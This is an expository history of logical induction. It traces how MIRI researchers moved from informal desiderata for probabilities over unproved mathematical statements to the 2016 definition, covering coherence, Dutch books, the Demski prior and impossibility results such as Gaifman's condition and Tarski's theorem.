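# From desiderata to definition in the development of logical induction

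## Why ordinary probability cannot express doubt about mathematics

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has neither proved nor refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined such reasoning and gave an algorithm that satisfies the definition. The statistician I. J. Good recognized as early as 1950 that standard probability theory cannot express doubt about mathematics, and philosophers have returned to the problem ever since. The 2016 result is interesting partly because of how it was reached. The researchers listed properties that good mathematical guesswork should have, found that some of these exclude one another, weakened others, and ended with a single condition about betting that implies most of the list.

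The work took place mainly between 2013 and 2016 around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The recurring contributors were Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski, Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Paul Christiano. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a survey of the problem, gave their reasons for studying it: most practical reasoning involves some doubt of this kind, nobody had a satisfactory theory of it, and anyone who hopes to build highly reliable artificial reasoners will need one.

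### A coin and a digit of pi

An observer who knows exactly which program a computer runs can still be unsure of its output, and Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two reasons why. The input may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see. Or the observer may have all the relevant information but not have done the calculation, for example if the program works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd.

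Doubt about the coin is empirical uncertainty. Someone has to look at the coin to resolve it, because thinking harder does not help. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then gives the new degree of belief. Doubt about the digit is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. The observer has a definition of pi that determines every digit, so removing the doubt requires further computation but no new observation of the outside world.

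People often hold graded beliefs about unsettled mathematical questions. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the digit of pi in position 10¹⁰⁰, which nobody has the means to compute, and gives each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. This seems sensible even though the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi. Similarly, before trying any divisors, a mathematician can say that a very large number N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, since primes near N have roughly that density. For a number of a hundred digits, this is about 1 in 230. Such beliefs also respond to evidence. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says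 that infinitely many pairs lie at a distance of exactly 2. Bayes' theorem, which seems the obvious way to calculate the size of that increase, is useless here.

### Proofs, programs and limits

A formal theory consists of a precisely specified language and a set of axioms written in it. Peano Arithmetic, the usual example, has axioms for the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line. A sentence is a theorem if it has a proof, and refutable if its negation has one. A theory is consistent if no sentence is both a theorem and refutable. Many sentences are neither, and these are called independent. The best-known example for Peano Arithmetic is the sentence expressing that theory's consistency.

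Claims about the digits of pi are never independent of Peano Arithmetic. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) note in *Inductive Coherence* that a step-by-step record of a computation amounts to a proof of its result. So whenever a program halts with some output, Peano Arithmetic can prove that it does, however long the program takes.

Universal claims behave differently. A Pi-1 sentence says that every natural number has some property which a machine can check for any given number. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is of this form. One counterexample would refute it, but no finite run of successes proves it, and a theory can contain a proof of every single instance while containing no proof of the generalization. (If a Pi-1 sentence is independent of Peano Arithmetic, it must in fact be true, because a counterexample would supply a refutation.)

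A function is computable if some program produces each of its values after finitely many steps. The number of steps can still be too large to be practical, so computer scientists also use a stricter notion called polynomial time. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs on the nth input is at most about some fixed power of n. For n = 100, a procedure that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes more than 10³⁰.

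The last notion is convergence. A sequence of probabilities, one for each day, converges to a limit if, for any margin, however small, all the probabilities from some day onward lie within that margin of the limit. There may be no way to tell when that day has come. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a crude reasoner that gives every sentence probability 0, works through all possible proofs in order, and changes a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. A program can compute these probabilities on any given day, and they converge to 1 for theorems and to 0 for everything else. But no program can compute the limit for every sentence. A sentence still at 0 after a year may have no proof, or it may have one that the search hasn't reached, and no general method can determine which.

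### What the axioms of probability demand

An assignment P of numbers between 0 and 1 to the sentences of a theory is coherent if it meets three conditions, which go back to the logician Haim Gaifman's work of 1964:

- if φ is a theorem, then P(φ) = 1;
- if φ is refutable, then P(φ) = 0;
- if it is a theorem that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

These are the ordinary axioms of probability, applied to sentences. They imply the familiar rule that a conclusion is always at least as probable as whatever implies it. Suppose it is a theorem that A implies B. Then A and not-B exclude each other, so P(A) + P(not-B) equals P(A or not-B), which cannot exceed 1. Since B and not-B also exclude each other, and "B or not-B" is a theorem, P(not-B) = 1 − P(B). Therefore P(A) ≤ P(B).

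Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, it is a theorem, and so is "1+1=2 implies φ", because any implication with a provable conclusion is itself provable. The rule then gives P(1+1=2) ≤ P(φ), so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the second condition requires P(φ) = 0. In either case, a coherent reasoner cannot give φ the sensible-looking probability of 1/10.

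The first condition already gives φ probability 1, so the argument does not strictly need the step through 1+1=2. But that step shows that exempting difficult theorems from the first condition would not avoid the problem. Anyone who keeps the rule about implications and is certain of even one theorem has to be certain of all of them. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one knows.

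A coherent reasoner can be unsure only about independent sentences, those that the theory neither proves nor disproves. Gaifman showed that every coherent assignment of probabilities corresponds to a weighting of the complete and consistent ways to settle these sentences. In the case of Peano Arithmetic, Yuan describes this as doubt about which of the many structures that satisfy the axioms is the true system of natural numbers. This doubt is real but rather unusual, and it does not extend to the digits of pi, which are the same in all of those structures. A coherent reasoner can also change its mind when it accepts a new axiom, but never because it has thought for longer, which is how mathematicians usually change theirs.

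In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest reading a coherent assignment as the state of knowledge of someone who has thought forever. No program can compute such a state. Suppose a program did compute a coherent assignment P. Then one could write another program, q, that computes the value of P for the sentence "q outputs 1" (a standard trick lets a program refer to its own code) and outputs 0 if that value is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. If q outputs 0, the sentence is refutable and its value should be 0, but it was above 1/2. If q outputs 1, the sentence is a theorem and its value should be 1, but it was at most 1/2. Either way, P is not coherent, which contradicts the assumption.

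### The bookie who knows one more theorem

Giving up the axioms of probability for mathematical claims would require answering a well-known defence of them, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave in papers published in 1931 and 1937. They treat a probability as a price. A reasoner who gives φ the probability p will buy or sell, for p dollars, a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the reasoner would accept at these prices but that together guarantee the reasoner a loss. Prices allow a Dutch book exactly when they violate the axioms, which is supposed to show that violating them is irrational.

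In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, "A or B" is a theorem, although neither A nor B is provable by itself, and the reasoner prices A at 20 cents and B at 30 cents. Coherent prices for the two would add up to at least a dollar. A bookie buys ten shares of each and pays $2 + $3 = $5. At least one of the two sentences is true, so the twenty shares are worth at least $10. The reasoner therefore loses at least $5, and the bookie doesn't need to know which sentence is true.

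The same reasoning is too strong, because it also faults a reasoner who merely hasn't finished a calculation. Suppose she prices each of the ten claims about the 87,653rd digit at 10 cents. The prices add up to a dollar, and she can't find anything wrong with them without computing the digit. A bookie who has computed it and found, say, a 7 buys 100 shares of that claim for $10 and is owed $100. If she prices any theorem at p dollars, with p below 1, someone who knows the proof can buy N shares and make N × (1 − p) dollars at no risk. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the point to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who wrote in 1990 that the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner does not. She can protect herself only by pricing every theorem at a full dollar, which would again make her logically omniscient.

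A bookie who has peeked at a coin can also take money from someone who offers even odds on it, but that doesn't make even odds irrational. The coin could have landed the other way, and the same bets would then have lost, so they were not a Dutch book. This defense doesn't work for the digit, because there is no possible case in which it is a 3. The classical definition therefore cannot distinguish a reasoner with foolish prices from one whose opponent has a faster computer. The difficulty seems to arise because the theory measures risk across possible cases, and those cases include only what someone with unlimited time to think could not rule out.

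The demand is also odd as practical advice. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reprinted 2012), Hacking discusses Leonard Savage's complaint that the theory requires a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi to compute that digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Hacking, and much later Christiano, proposed requiring P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Until there is a proof, the reasoner may then assign probability 1/10 to the digit being a 3, but may also assign 99% or nearly any other value. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the proposal leaves open which probabilities one should have before the proof, which was the original question. Their own remedy also weakens the Dutch book argument, but does so by limiting how much computing the bookie may do.

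### Formalizing a notion that nobody can test

To formalize an informal notion is to replace it with an exact definition, so that questions about the notion become questions that a proof can settle. Polynomial time, for example, replaces the vague word "quick" with "at most a fixed power of n steps". The fit is imperfect, since a procedure that needs n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as quick but would never finish in practice. No theorem could certify the fit, because the informal notion is not a mathematical object. People judge such a definition by trying it on cases and by whether it is good to work with. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose polynomial time for its convenient mathematical properties, and they note that a stricter limit would give a less capable reasoner with a better running time.

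Even the informal idea of doubt about mathematics is unclear. Someone trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture knows what success would look like, but someone trying to find the right probabilities for unproved sentences does not. Truth is not much use as the standard, at least for individual sentences, because the most accurate probability for any claim about a digit is 1 or 0, so the answer of 1/10 is never right. That answer also violates coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a major obstacle in the field is that nobody is clear about what a satisfactory solution would be.

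Yuan divides the problem into two questions: what criteria make an assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements reasonable, and how hard it is to find an assignment that meets them. The second question is ordinary mathematics, but work on it requires at least a provisional answer to the first. Researchers have commonly started by listing properties that a good reasoner should intuitively have, seventeen of them in the 2016 paper, before knowing whether one reasoner could have them all.

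## The list of desiderata for a good reasoner

Garrabrant and colleagues explain that they list desiderata because nobody has a solution, and researchers can examine the listed properties for patterns, relationships and combinations that no reasoner could satisfy. Savage had already stated several formal desiderata in 1967, and Eells named more in 1990.

MIRI's April 2016 announcement, *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, gives an example of the kind of question at stake. Someone has to sort a dataset and can use either of two standard methods, quicksort or mergesort. Quicksort is usually faster, but it may not be on this dataset. Running both would show which is faster, but would defeat the purpose of choosing. She clearly knows something relevant, but ordinary probability theory doesn't specify which part of that knowledge to use or how. A list of desiderata doesn't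 specify this either, but it can rule out some ways of arriving at an estimate.

### Seventeen old ideas

Garrabrant and colleagues present their list as historical context and trace thirteen of its seventeen desiderata to 1967 or earlier. Calibration goes back at least to Blaise Pascal, a founder of probability theory, and self-trust to the mathematician David Hilbert, who in 1902 wanted logical systems that could justify confidence in their own methods. The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Jaakko Hintikka contributed non-dogmatism and introspection in 1962, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction followed in 1964. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised the problem of old evidence in 1980, and Demski gave what seems to be the first formal statement of uniform non-dogmatism in 2012. The tracing is looser for efficiency, where they cite only related work, the earliest being Herbert Simon's on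 bounded rationality (1982), and for questions about impossible situations, where they list several philosophers, beginning with Cohen (1990).

| Desideratum | Requirement | Earliest source | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computable approximability | A program can compute the probabilities and their revisions | Good, 1950 | Method |
| 2. Coherence in the limit | The beliefs that the reasoner approaches agree with logic | Gaifman, 1964 | Finished beliefs |
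| 3. Approximate coherence | Beliefs roughly respect logical relations between sentences that still lack proofs | Good, 1950 | Beliefs along the way |
| 4. Learning of statistical patterns | Without better information, a claim gets the rate at which similar claims are true | Savage, 1967 | Beliefs along the way |
| 5. Calibration | Among claims with probability p, a proportion of about p are true | Pascal | Beliefs along the way |
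| 6. Non-dogmatism | No sentence stays at 0 or 1 without a disproof or a proof | Carnap, 1962 | Finished beliefs |
| 7. Uniform non-dogmatism | A consistent theory keeps a probability above 0 as a whole, if a program can list its axioms | Demski, 2012 | Finished beliefs |
| 8. Universal inductivity | With enough time, the reasoner does as well as Solomonoff's ideal predictor | Solomonoff, 1964 | Finished beliefs |
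| 9. Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Good, 1950 | Beliefs along the way |
| 10. Introspection | A reasoner who knows something knows that she knows it | Hintikka, 1962 | Self-knowledge |
| 11. Self-trust | The reasoner expects her later beliefs to be more accurate than her present ones | Hilbert, 1902 | Self-knowledge |
| 12. Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice | Hacking, 1967 | Beliefs along the way |
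| 13. Gaifman inductivity | Belief in a universal claim approaches certainty as the reasoner sees all its instances | Gaifman, 1964 | Finished beliefs |
| 14. Efficiency | The algorithm runs fast enough for practical use | Simon, 1982 (related work) | Method |
| 15. Decision rationality | The reasoner directs her computing effort to claims that matter for a decision | Savage, 1967 | Method |
| 16. Answers to counterpossible questions | The reasoner gives sensible answers about impossible situations | Cohen, 1990 | Beliefs along the way |
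| 17. Use of old evidence | Facts that people already knew can support a new theory that explains them | Glymour, 1980 | Beliefs along the way |

### Where each desideratum applies

The kinds in the last column differ in where one would look for a failure. For computability, efficiency and decision rationality, one looks at the algorithm and the resources it needs to run. A method that had to run both quicksort and mergesort before it gave a probability would be computable but pointless, so efficiency needs its own entry. Decision rationality addresses Savage's complaint about the remote digit of pi by requiring the reasoner to think about a claim only until the right decision is clear. In an early draft from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues instead grouped the properties of their algorithm as inductive, deductive and reflective.

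Conditions on finished beliefs concern the probabilities a reasoner would reach if she thought forever. The crude reasoner who gives every sentence probability 0 until she finds a proof satisfies the first item on the list. But if φ is an independent sentence, she will never prove φ or not-φ, so both will stay at probability 0 forever, while coherence in the limit requires their probabilities to add up to 1.

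She also violates non-dogmatism. The concern comes from Bayes' theorem, which computes a new probability by multiplying the old one by a factor that depends on the evidence, so no evidence can raise a probability of 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised reserving 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true, a rule he named Cromwell's law. A reasoner who doesn't know all the logical truths can't follow the rule in that form, so the natural extension reserves 0 and 1 for statements with a disproof or a proof.

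Uniform non-dogmatism excludes a case that non-dogmatism alone allows. Peano Arithmetic has infinitely many axioms. A reasoner could give the first axiom probability 1/2, the first two together 1/4, the first three together 1/8, and so on. Every conjunction has a positive probability, but that probability is below one in a million after twenty axioms and goes to 0 in the limit, so the reasoner has ruled the theory out. Uniform non-dogmatism requires these probabilities to stay above some fixed positive number.

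The standard for universal inductivity comes from Solomonoff, who described an ideal predictor called the universal semimeasure. It gives some probability to every computable sequence of observations and more to simpler hypotheses, and it predicts as well as any computable predictor, to within a constant amount of error. No program can compute it, so the desideratum requires a reasoner to match it only when given enough time.

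These conditions leave a great deal open. *Thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* distinguishes a logical prior, an assignment of degrees of belief that people usually require to be coherent, from the problem of making predictions under time limits, where a quickly computable function has to anticipate a slower one. A reasoner whose final beliefs are perfect could still give absurd answers for longer than anyone lives, so the list also includes conditions on its beliefs along the way.

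One desideratum, the use of old evidence, shows how much a limited reasoner differs from an ideal one. Astronomers had long known of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain, and once Einstein produced general relativity, physicists counted the anomaly as strong evidence for it. A perfect Bayesian could not have reacted this way. She has considered every hypothesis from the start and already scored each one against everything she knows, so a known fact cannot add further support. People are bad at thinking up hypotheses, so a good new one gains support from facts they already knew.

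The two items on self-knowledge, introspection and self-trust, concern the reasoner's beliefs about her own beliefs, and intuition is less reliable here. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt whether introspection is desirable, since a reasoner might reasonably have knowledge that she doesn't know she has, and it is unclear where the chain of "she knows that she knows that she knows" should stop. Gödel, Kleene and Rosser showed in 1934 that strong forms of self-trust are impossible for systems of formal proof, yet mathematicians trust their future reasoning most of the time and seem to do well by it.

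### A program that cannot output both 0 and 1

A case from the 2016 paper illustrates approximate coherence. Let prg be a program that takes a number and returns a number, let A be the claim that prg(7) = 0, and let B be the claim that prg(7) = 1. Suppose running prg on 7 takes a thousand days. A reasoner might assign 100% to both claims for 999 days and correct herself on the last day. Coherence in the limit permits this, because convergence doesn't depend on any finite stretch of time. Yet on each of the first 999 days she would pay $2 for one share in A and one in B, and the pair can't be worth more than $1.

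She could have noticed the mistake in less than a thousand days, because it takes very little reasoning to see that a program has at most one output for a given input. Once she has seen this, approximate coherence requires P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1. The sum may be lower than 1, since prg(7) might be 5, or the program might never halt. The desideratum requires her beliefs to reflect the relation between the two claims early, since it takes little computation to find, even when finding out which claim is true takes an enormous amount.

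How early the constraint should apply is disputed. On Hacking's proposal, it applies once the reasoner knows the logical relation. Dogramaci (2018) defends a similar solution based on rules for how a person should reason over time, so the idea still has support despite the objection that it gives no guidance before a proof. Hacking's proposal handles prg(7) well. The April 2016 announcement sets the harder task of noticing patterns in what is provable before the proofs are found. If the reasoner has checked two programs on a long run of inputs without both returning 1 on the same input, and a proof that they don't exists for every input, she should begin to treat "both return 1" as excluded for new inputs too, which Hacking's rule doesn't require.

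Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes a further way to weaken coherence, from a MIRI workshop held in December 2013. He imagines a mathematician whose finite memory contains only a set S of sentences. Her beliefs must satisfy three rules, but only within S:

- a trivially true sentence gets probability 1;
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ), whenever all these sentences are in S;
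- two sentences get the same probability if there is a proof of their equivalence that uses only sentences in S.

Suppose S contains the short argument that A and B can't both be true. Then P(A and B) = 0, and the second rule gives P(A) = P(A and not-B). This can't exceed P(not-B), which is 1 − P(B), so P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1. The full run of prg on 7 may be far too long to fit in S, in which case the rules don't require her to know the answer. She misses nothing that has a proof inside S, but coherence may not help her at all if the proof needs even one sentence from outside S.

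### Which claims are similar

Under the desideratum about statistical patterns, a reasoner who knows nothing that bears on a particular claim should go by the rate at which similar claims are true. She should therefore assign probability 1/10 to each possible value of a remote digit of pi, as long as she has no efficient way to guess the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues defend this with the example of someone who is almost sure, for no reason, that the digit in position 10¹⁰⁰ is a 9. We would distrust that person's methods, even though nobody can show that the answer is wrong.

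The difficulty is deciding which claims count as "similar". A hundred-digit number has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime. If its last digit is 7, the chance rises to about 1 in 92, since every large prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. If its digits also don't add up to a multiple of 3, the chance rises to about 1 in 61. Each narrower class uses more of the information available to the reasoner, but the narrowest contains only the number itself, so the rate there is 0 or 1. The desideratum therefore needs to limit the classes, presumably to those the reasoner can recognize without doing the computation she is trying to avoid. MIRI concedes that working out what counts as a similar claim is part of the problem, and Garrabrant and colleagues call this desideratum difficult to state formally.

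Approximate coherence concerns logical relations between claims, such as implication and exclusion, while this desideratum concerns frequencies among claims that may have no logical connection. A reasoner could be good at either and very bad at the other. For example, a reasoner that gives one possible value of a digit of pi 90%, another 10% and the remaining eight 0% is coherent, but its 90% is still baseless.

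### Proposals that the list excludes

A desideratum that every candidate satisfies can't help us choose between them. Computability, the first on the list, does rule out some candidates, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that it is "not without its teeth". In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues asked what probability a sentence should have, given the probabilities of some others, and built their answer on Gaifman's work and on non-dogmatic priors. Their distribution has many attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Demski then showed that it has no computable approximation, so anyone who requires computability has to reject it, however well it meets the other desiderata.

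The statistical desideratum counts against the Demski prior, which does have such an approximation. This prior comes from a process that builds a complete theory at random. The process picks a sentence with probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length, so short sentences tend to come first. It keeps picking sentences this way indefinitely, skipping any that contradict the earlier choices or follow from them. The probability of φ is the chance that φ is true in the resulting theory. Hahn thought this prior came closest to being satisfactory of those then available, but he reports a flaw that Christiano had found.

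In a scaled-down example, a reasoner learns that exactly ninety of a hundred sentences, φ(1) to φ(100), are true. The sentences have no logical connection with anything, so the reasoner should give each a probability of about 0.9. The random process in effect tosses a fair coin for each sentence it reaches. After about twenty tosses it has used up the ten false ones and must label the remaining eighty true, which gives the correct total of ninety. If the order were random, each sentence would have a one-fifth chance of being decided by a coin toss and would otherwise be labeled true, so its probability would be the correct 0.9. But the process tends to reach short sentences first, so their probabilities stay near 0.5.

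The result is stranger in Hahn's own example, which has 10¹⁰⁰ sentences. Some gigantic numbers can be described very briefly, for example as a tower of exponents. A sentence about such a number is also short, so the prior assigns it a probability of about 0.5 too, even though only its short description sets the number apart. In effect, the prior treats short claims as likely exceptions to any broad trend. Workshop participants considered several repairs but finished none of them. The most promising was to state the trend in terms of a sentence drawn at random with the same preference for short sentences, but the language of the theory cannot refer to that preference.

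This objection was possible only because the workshop had made "go by the rate among similar claims" exact enough to calculate with, by conditioning on a stated frequency and looking at one instance. The item on counterpossible questions, which concern suppositions that contradict mathematics, is less exact. Asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, a mathematician might reply that there would be non-modular elliptic curves, whereas in formal logic a contradiction implies every sentence. The desideratum rules out the answer that everything follows, but otherwise requires only a "reasonable" answer, and it is hard to see how a proposal could clearly fail that standard.

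Calibration has a clear definition, but it is useful mainly alongside other desiderata. It requires, for example, that about 30% of the claims a reasoner assigns probability 30% be true. A reasoner who assigns 50% to every sentence and its negation is perfectly calibrated about the digits of pi, because exactly one sentence in each pair is true, but she has learned nothing about those digits.

### The lists before 2016

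The December 2013 workshop was looking for the best prior over mathematical statements, and according to Hahn it settled "very roughly" on four properties beyond coherence:

- the prior should be computable from S, with a quick way to approximate the effect of a new axiom;
- as S grows to include the whole language, the probabilities should approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which sentences enter;
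- unless coherence forces a sentence of length ℓ to 0, its probability should be at least 2 to the power of minus ℓ;
- an instance of a sequence of claims should get roughly the frequency that the reasoner has learned for the sequence, unless coherence demands otherwise.

Computability, efficiency, updating on new information, coherence in the limit and statistical patterns are all recognizable in this list. The rule about length is similar to non-dogmatism but stricter, because it sets a specific minimum probability. For example, a ten-symbol sentence in a two-symbol alphabet must have a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. Hahn writes that the item about frequencies was the subtle one and took up most of the discussion.

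Christiano's report *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* followed in June 2014. In the abstract that MIRI published, he proposes a tractable algorithm and says the core difficulty is relaxing logical consistency for a reasoner with limited resources while keeping its ability to draw useful inferences and update correctly on evidence. Efficiency, approximate coherence and approximate Bayesianism appear again here, but as constraints on one algorithm rather than as a list. He also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so an observation can be evidence for an abstract mathematical claim.

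Soares and Fallenstein's *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, which MIRI released in January 2015, surveys historical results and open problems. It discusses which logically impossible possibilities a reasoner should consider and what prior probabilities she should give them. Its desiderata were for priors, and one reader objected that a prior can have properties that its computable approximations lack. Soares replied that he used the desiderata to test whether an idea was worth pursuing, and that he expected the prior and its approximation to develop together.

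Counting these and the other work that Garrabrant and colleagues cite, at least eleven of the seventeen items had been proposed by the end of 2015. In that other work, Hutter and colleagues argued for Gaifman inductivity, Demski stated uniform non-dogmatism, Christiano and others formalized a version of introspection in 2013, and Soares and Fallenstein pointed out in 2015 that some decision-making algorithms depend on counterpossible questions.

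The remaining six desiderata are calibration, universal inductivity, self-trust, approximate inexploitability, decision rationality and old evidence. For these, the 2016 paper cites older work in statistics, logic, philosophy and computer science, but no earlier MIRI report. The most likely explanation is that the researchers collected them afterwards, when they wrote up the history. However, the citations are only weak evidence of what the researchers had in mind. MIRI says that Garrabrant's results of early 2016 grew out of a response to Solomonoff's theory, so he knew the standard behind universal inductivity well before it was listed as a desideratum.

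It seems clear that the work did not begin with the seventeen items as a specification. In April 2016, five months before the paper came out, the announcement named just two properties, approximate coherence and the learning of statistical patterns, and reported that the group could achieve either one but not yet both.

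## Desiderata that cannot all be met

Some of the seventeen desiderata are incompatible. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no reasoner can combine computable approximation, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity, which requires her belief in a universal claim to approach certainty as she sees all its instances. Each looks harmless by itself. The proof is fairly short and relies on a 1930s theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski about what arithmetic can express.

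### What Gaifman's condition demands

Let φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on be the instances of a universal claim, and let P be the reasoner's final probabilities. Gaifman's condition is:

P(for every n, φ(n)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n))

The probability on the right can't rise as n grows, because each conjunction implies the shorter ones. It also can't fall below the probability on the left, because the universal claim implies every conjunction. So the condition requires the probability on the right to converge to the one on the left.

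A gap would keep the reasoner from approaching certainty about a universal claim, however many successes she saw. Suppose she gives the claim probability 0.2, while her probability that the first n instances all hold falls towards 0.25 as n grows. After she has seen n successes, Bayes' theorem gives the claim a probability of 0.2 divided by the probability of those successes. This ratio climbs towards 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 and never passes it. If the probability of n successes fell towards 0.2 instead, the ratio would climb towards 1. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter and colleagues prove the general rule that the probability of a universal claim approaches 1 as successes accumulate exactly when there is no gap and the claim's initial probability is above 0.

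The missing 0.05 is the probability that the claim holds for 0, 1, 2 and every later number but is still false. The usual axioms allow this. Hutter and colleagues describe a structure that contains the ordinary numbers plus a second chain of objects, endless in both directions, and a property that holds of everything except one object in the second chain. No numeral refers to that object, so every instance that anyone can write down is true, yet the universal claim is false. The Demski prior assigns some probability to structures like this one, which is why it fails Gaifman's condition.

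Gaifman's condition also conflicts with non-dogmatism, at least on the strict reading that reserves probability 1 for sentences with a proof. The consistency of Peano Arithmetic is the claim that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. Every instance of this claim is a theorem, because a machine can check any particular proof. Coherence therefore gives each finite conjunction of instances probability 1, and Gaifman's condition then gives the whole claim probability 1, even though Peano Arithmetic does not prove its own consistency.

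One could reply that a belief is not dogmatic if every instance of it has a proof. Hutter and colleagues, who faced the same conflict, chose a weaker rule, under which a sentence must have a probability above 0 if it is true in some structure where every object has a name. In arithmetic, this rule gives every true sentence a probability above 0, but it lets a reasoner assign probability 0 to "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" without disproving it.

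### Certainty about every truth of arithmetic

If P is coherent, with Peano Arithmetic as the background theory, and satisfies Gaifman's condition for all universal claims, then P gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. For example, P gives the twin prime conjecture, that for every n there is a prime p above n such that p + 2 is also prime, probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

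1. Remove both quantifiers ("for every n" and "there is a p") and put in numbers, as in "17 is above 10, and 17 and 19 are both prime". Peano Arithmetic proves such a sentence if it is true and refutes it if it is false, so coherence gives it probability 1 or 0.
2. Restore "there is a p". For n = 10, the true sentence about 17 implies that some p works, so "there is a p above 10" also gets probability 1. If no p worked for some other n, each sentence "this p does not work" would have probability 1. Gaifman's condition would then give probability 1 to "no p works", leaving 0 for "there is a p".
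3. Restore "for every n". If each n has its p, every instance has probability 1 by step 2. So does every finite conjunction of instances, because it can fail only if one of its members fails, and each member fails with probability 0. Gaifman's condition then gives the conjecture probability 1. If some n has no p, that instance has probability 0, and so does the conjecture, which implies it.

So P assigns 1 to the twin prime conjecture if it is true and 0 if it is false, although nobody knows which it is. The same argument works for every sentence of arithmetic, because each is equivalent to a string of quantifiers followed by a statement that a machine can check, and steps 2 and 3 restore the quantifiers one at a time.

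Sentences have code numbers, so a formula of arithmetic can be about sentences. Tarski's theorem is that no such formula is true of exactly the code numbers of true sentences. If one were, we could use it to build a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true", with the same trick that lets a program refer to its own code. L would then be true exactly if it were not true.

Arithmetic can, however, describe anything that a program approximates. Suppose a program outputs a probability P_n(φ) on day n, and these outputs converge to P(φ). Arithmetic can describe each step of a program, so it can express this condition on φ:

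There is a day N such that P_n(φ) is above 1/2 on every day n after N.

The outputs converge to 1 if φ is true and to 0 if φ is false, so the condition holds exactly when φ is true. The condition would therefore define truth in arithmetic. Tarski showed that this is impossible, so no program approximates P.

This result is strong because approximation is an easy standard to meet. Lecture notes from Dartmouth's *Math 29* (2022) define it, for functions on whole numbers, as a process that may change its guess finitely many times before it settles. Such a process can therefore identify the programs that halt, much as the crude reasoner who starts every sentence at 0 identifies the theorems. It cannot identify the truths of arithmetic, and still could not if it were able to look up which programs halt.

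### Retreating to Pi-1 sentences

That argument can be repeated for any number of quantifiers, so the natural response is to weaken the requirement. Perhaps a reasoner only needs to become certain of the true Pi-1 sentences, such as Goldbach's conjecture if it is true. This would still be useful. If a program can list a theory's axioms, the theory's consistency is a Pi-1 sentence, so the reasoner would eventually become certain that every consistent theory of this kind is consistent. The weaker requirement is easy to meet on its own, since a program can give each Pi-1 sentence probability 1 and change it to 0 if it finds a counterexample.

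The trouble starts with Pi-2 sentences, which have one more quantifier. A Pi-2 sentence claims that for every number x there is a number y such that x and y stand in some relation that a machine can check. The twin prime conjecture has this form. If someone searches for a pair of twin primes above 10¹⁰⁰ for a year and finds none, they haven't found a counterexample, because the next candidate might be a pair. By contrast, a finite calculation could confirm a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.

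Will Sawin and Demski wrote up a theorem about this case after a workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their report in December 2014. By the theorem, a computable reasoner that converges on believing the true Pi-1 sentences and has some plausible coherence properties must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Pi-2 sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the required coherence as very weak.

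A standard self-reference argument reaches the same conclusion and shows how little coherence is enough. It needs two rules, and both may hold only up to an error that shrinks to nothing over time:

- **Implication:** if Peano Arithmetic proves that A implies B, her probability for B is at least her probability for A.
- **Negation:** her probabilities for A and not-A add up to 1.

Let G be the sentence "From some day on, the reasoner's probability for G stays below 99%." Suppose G is true, and the day is day 500. Then "on every day after day 500, her probability for G is below 99%" is a true Pi-1 sentence, because anyone can check a given day by running her program. She therefore becomes certain of it. It implies G, so she becomes certain of G too, and her probability for G rises above 99%. That contradicts the supposition, so G is false.

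Since G is false, her probability for G is at least 99% on infinitely many days. By the negation rule, her probability for not-G is about 1% or less on those days. But not-G is the true Pi-2 sentence "for every day there is a later day on which her probability for G is at least 99%." Changing 99% to 99.9999% adds only a few symbols to the sentence and lowers the bound on her probability for not-G from about 1% to about one in a million.

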